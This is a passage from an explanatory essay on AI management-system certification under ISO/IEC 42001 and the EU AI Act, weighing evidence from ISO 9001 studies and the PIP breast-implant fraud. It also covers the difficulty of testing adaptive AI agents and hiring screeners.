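Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential information, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If not, the audit must wait until the client arranges access. A company could therefore get a certificate without showing an auditor its source code or training data, if the certifier judged the other evidence sufficient.

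### Reading a certificate

A certificate shows that an independent body found that the management system met the standard within a stated scope. It must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, because two certified companies may have chosen different controls. It must also state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. The company with the CV screener could advertise a certified management system, but it could not use the certificate to put a mark of approval on the software. A separate product certification scheme may accept the certificate as evidence to avoid repeating work, but the product must still meet that scheme's own requirements.

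Companies' public statements can be less specific than the certificate. Genesys, which sells customer service software, describes its certification on the web page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* as demonstrating that it applies the principles of an AI management system and the standard's controls. The page gives the certification's territorial relevance as "Global" but does not specify which products are in scope. A customer would need the certificate to find that out, and the statement of applicability to find out which controls apply. The standard requires an organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", which leaves the company some room to refuse.

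## Does controlling the process control the risks of an AI system?

A certificate shows that a company's management system met a standard, but not whether meeting it made anyone safer. Manufacturing has the longest record on that question.

### What certification changed in factories

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. Afterwards, the adopters went out of business far less often. The adopters that survived also grew faster than the surviving non-adopters in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

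This is weak evidence about product safety. The injuries were to the companies' workers, not to people who used their products. Faster growth could mean that the products improved or that many buyers accept only certified suppliers. Matching also cannot remove every difference between the groups, since a well-run company may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to survive.

Gray, Anand and Roth (2015), in *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance*, addressed the question more directly by studying plants that make medical devices. The FDA inspects these plants, so the researchers could measure compliance without relying on the companies or their certifiers. They matched certified plants with uncertified ones and followed them over time. Plants that obtained certificates before certification had spread through the industry complied significantly better than their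 matches. The difference was smaller for plants certified later, and compliance deteriorated in the years after certification.

Perhaps the early plants sought certification to improve their work, and the later ones because customers pressured them. If so, a legal duty may resemble late certification in its effects, because it also binds companies that would never have chosen a QMS. The deterioration suggests that an assessment before release will protect people less each year unless somebody keeps checking.

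The FDA had also aligned its quality rules with the ISO standards of the 1990s, so its inspectors looked for much the same things as the certifiers. The study shows that early-certified plants followed quality rules better, at least for a while, but not that their devices harmed fewer patients.

### An approved quality system and the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. EU law required a notified body to approve its quality system, and PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to do this. Around 2000, PIP's managers began filling some implants with a much cheaper industrial silicone, as Verbruggen and van Leeuwen recount in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. They kept purchases of industrial silicone out of the company's records and falsified invoices to suggest that PIP had bought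 enough medical silicone. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, never examined an implant and approved the company each time.

French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million defective implants, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, which puts the number of victims at 400,000. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) puts the number of victims at about 300,000 and cites a British report that the implants ruptured twice as often as other implants.

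Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that a check of delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive on medical devices required of a notified body. The EU court held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine the manufacturer's business records.

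However, a notified body that had evidence of a possible breach had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. These included making sure the manufacturer followed its approved quality system and deciding whether the certification could continue. The Court also held that notified bodies are involved in order to protect the people who use the devices. It left national law to determine when a negligent body must compensate them.

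France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, later found in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) that TÜV's auditors did have such evidence. The purchase orders they checked showed too little approved gel for the number of implants PIP was making, and the accounts available to them showed no purchases of it in 2004. The court said this justified an unannounced visit. It also found that the auditors had played down serious, recurring departures from the approved quality system, including in sterilisation and complaint handling, while growing closer to the company. The court confirmed the liability of TÜV Rheinland's French company, which had worked on the audits as a subcontractor, and sent the unresolved parts of the litigation to another appeal court. TÜV's lawyer objected that PIP had committed the deception, not the company that validated its procedures.

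This one deliberate fraud shows which checks were missing, though it cannot show how often unsafe products go undetected under approved quality systems. An auditor could have compared the gel PIP bought with the implants it made, or opened some implants. If half the implants in a batch contained industrial gel, a laboratory that tested five picked at random would have missed the fraud only about 3% of the time.

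EU device law has since made unannounced audits a regular duty of notified bodies. In December 2025, the Commission proposed limiting these audits to cases with a specific cause and making surveillance audits less frequent, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). The change to unannounced audits would bring the law closer to what applied in the PIP case, where a notified body had to act only once it had evidence of a problem.

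TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV companies, objects in *Medizinprodukte* that many defects would then come to light only after someone suspected a problem or a device had harmed someone. It also warns that the reform threatens the economic basis of notified bodies, so the association has a financial interest in the outcome. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and TÜV-Verband criticised the result as a missed chance to improve patient safety.

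### The case for regulating management

To prevent food poisoning, for example, regulators could prescribe a type of oven, limit the bacteria in the finished meal, or require each factory to work out where bacteria might survive in its own process, plan controls and follow the plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the last approach its name and compares it with the other two, using cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

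Management-based regulation suits fields where companies differ so much that no single technology fits them all, and where regulators cannot easily measure the outcome they care about. It uses the company's knowledge of its own process, which is usually better than the regulator's. But the regulator must be able to tell a good plan from a bad one, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that "good management" is ambiguous. They conclude that regulators have to intervene at several stages of production and so become far more involved in private business than they do under other kinds of regulation.

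There is some evidence that the approach can reduce harm. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007) examines US state programmes that required manufacturing plants to review their processes and set goals and procedures for preventing pollution. Plants under these programmes reduced their toxic chemical releases by more pounds than other plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

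This comes closer to measuring harm than either ISO 9001 study does, although the programmes dealt with pollution, which is easier to count than unfair decisions. Coglianese and Nash are more cautious in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They think such strategies can help, but are unlikely to produce large or reliable enough results to be the main way of protecting the environment.

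AI seems to meet both conditions that favour this approach. Software that sorts CVs has little in common with software that reads X-rays, and nobody keeps statistics on suitable applicants who never got an interview. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for management-based regulation of AI on similar grounds in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They think fixed rules, or guardrails, cannot suit a technology that varies and changes so much. They prefer a flexible "leash", but say it protects other people only if someone holds it firmly.

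For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, the provider assesses its own quality management system, and no authority has to review it before the AI system goes on sale. The Act also requires results such as accuracy and human oversight, but it sets no general numerical thresholds for them, so much depends on how the provider turns these requirements into limits.

### A shaft has a tolerance

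The factory in the earlier example knew what diameter its customer wanted and how far a shaft could deviate from it. The provider of an AI system that assesses CVs can't write an equivalent specification, because it would have to list the right response to every CV an applicant might submit.

Software also fails differently from shafts. A lathe makes every shaft slightly different, and process control keeps the differences small, but copies of a program are identical. If the program's design puts a group of applicants at a disadvantage, every copy does the same, and more consistent production will not help. The useful parts of a QMS for an AI provider are therefore mostly the controls on design, testing and changes.

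Under Article 17 and EN 18286, the provider has to fill in the missing specification by choosing tests and limits and justifying them. Once a company has written down that the rejection rates of suitable women and men may differ by at most 3 percentage points, its engineers can test whether the system meets that limit, and an authority can dispute the limit itself.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes the assessment of a program that recognises emotions in faces, originally used in an art installation where a film changes with the viewer's expression. The researchers rebuilt the program and assessed it with a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They examined reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions. The first assessment showed that the data contained too little information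 on race, age and other characteristics to judge fairness properly. This led the researchers to switch to datasets with the necessary information, improve the model and repeat the assessment. The new version was more accurate and met the criteria for both dimensions. But the same researchers improved the system and judged it, and they did not study its effects on people in use.

A provider can still set limits only for the problems it thinks of, and some of those limits are hard to test. Suppose 60 of the 4,000 applicants in the CV screener's test set are women over 55 with foreign qualifications, and the software rejects about 7% of them. The standard error of that rate is 3.3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a disadvantage of 3 points. The company could collect more CVs from this group, but not from every combination of age, sex, origin and occupation. Article 17 can make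 a provider justify the limits it chose, but the list may still be incomplete.

### The system in use may differ from the one tested

A provider updates its software, suppliers replace the models inside it and customers find new uses for it. Any of these changes can make an earlier test irrelevant. A QMS deals with these changes through change control, which requires a new test before a change goes live, and monitoring, which is meant to catch what change control misses. With the CV screener, monitoring revealed the supplier's faulty date reader, but only after weeks of wrongful rejections.

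Both methods depend on tracing behaviour back to a known version of the system, which is harder with AI agents. Agents plan a series of steps and carry them out with tools such as databases and email, without a person approving each step. A recruitment agent might rank CVs, interview applicants by chat, book appointments and send rejections. Some agents also store memories and adjust their behaviour in response to feedback.

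Suppose 200 employers use the same recruitment agent, and it remembers the corrections each employer's staff make. After six months, the employers are in effect using 200 different screeners. The provider has tested none of them in their present form, and no engineer has released an update that would have triggered a new test.

Changes that the provider defined in advance need no new conformity assessment, so it has to be decided where expected adaptation ends and a substantial modification begins, which is difficult. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Their paper is a legal analysis, based partly on January 2026 drafts of the European standards, and does not measure how often agents drift or how much harm this causes.

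Their conclusion does not rule out every agent that adapts. The provider of the recruitment agent could save each employer's version of its memory, log every action and repeat a fixed set of tests each week. It could also restrict what the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues discuss minimising an agent's permissions and enforcing them outside the model. If the agent's account cannot send email, for example, the agent cannot email rejections to applicants, however much its behaviour has changed. They consider the provider's basic compliance task to be a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. If the provider still cannot trace the drift, a working QMS should stop the release.

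### Procedures that exist only on paper

A company may write excellent procedures and then ignore them. PIP deceived an outside auditor for years, and a provider that assesses itself does not have to persuade an auditor. Even without fraud, staff may follow a procedure carefully before an assessment and then gradually stop, which could explain the deterioration that Gray and colleagues found.

The AI Act counters this with duties to report serious incidents and with market surveillance authorities that can demand documents and impose fines. Written procedures make the authorities' work easier. If a company's records describe a test it never ran, an authority can treat the records as evidence of deception without debating what good practice requires. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that a French appeal court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for offences that included defrauding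 TÜV.

But public surveillance took about ten years to uncover PIP's breast implant fraud, although the harm was relatively visible. A woman whose implant ruptures may see a doctor, who can report the case. A wrongly rejected job applicant gets the same email as other rejected applicants. Only a comparison of many applications would reveal a pattern of wrongful rejections, and the provider is the company most likely to make one. If the provider documents its monitoring but doesn't carry it out, the authority may receive no incident report. Incident reporting duties are therefore likely to work better for AI in medical devices than for recruitment software, unless authorities also test systems on their own initiative.

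### Joining evidence about the process to evidence about the product

Safety engineers want evidence about both the process, such as a record that a qualified person reviewed the design, and the product, such as a measured failure rate. Careful work makes faults less likely but cannot show that a particular system is free of them. A test can reveal a fault, but only in the version and under the conditions tested. The two kinds of evidence support each other, because good records show whether the version on sale is the one that passed and whether the company left out any failed tests.

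Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, apply this idea to the Act. They divide its demands into eleven broad requirements and list ways to check each one, covering the data, the model, the company's processes and the final product. Some checks are controls, such as confirming that a human can take over from the system at any time, and others are tests, such as attacking the system to find its weaknesses. Buscemi and colleagues regard the two as complementary because controls establish accountability and traceability, while tests provide empirical evidence. Autischer and colleagues likewise found in the emotion-recognition project that testing revealed reliability problems that assessing documents alone could have missed.

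An AI provider therefore needs test results for the system itself as well as a QMS that follows EN 18286.

None of these recent studies measures whether a provider's QMS reduces harm. Buscemi and colleagues offer a verification method and illustrate it with an automotive system, Autischer and colleagues improve a single program, and Nannini and colleagues interpret the law. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared injuries, unlawful rejections or other harm caused by AI systems from providers with and without a QMS.
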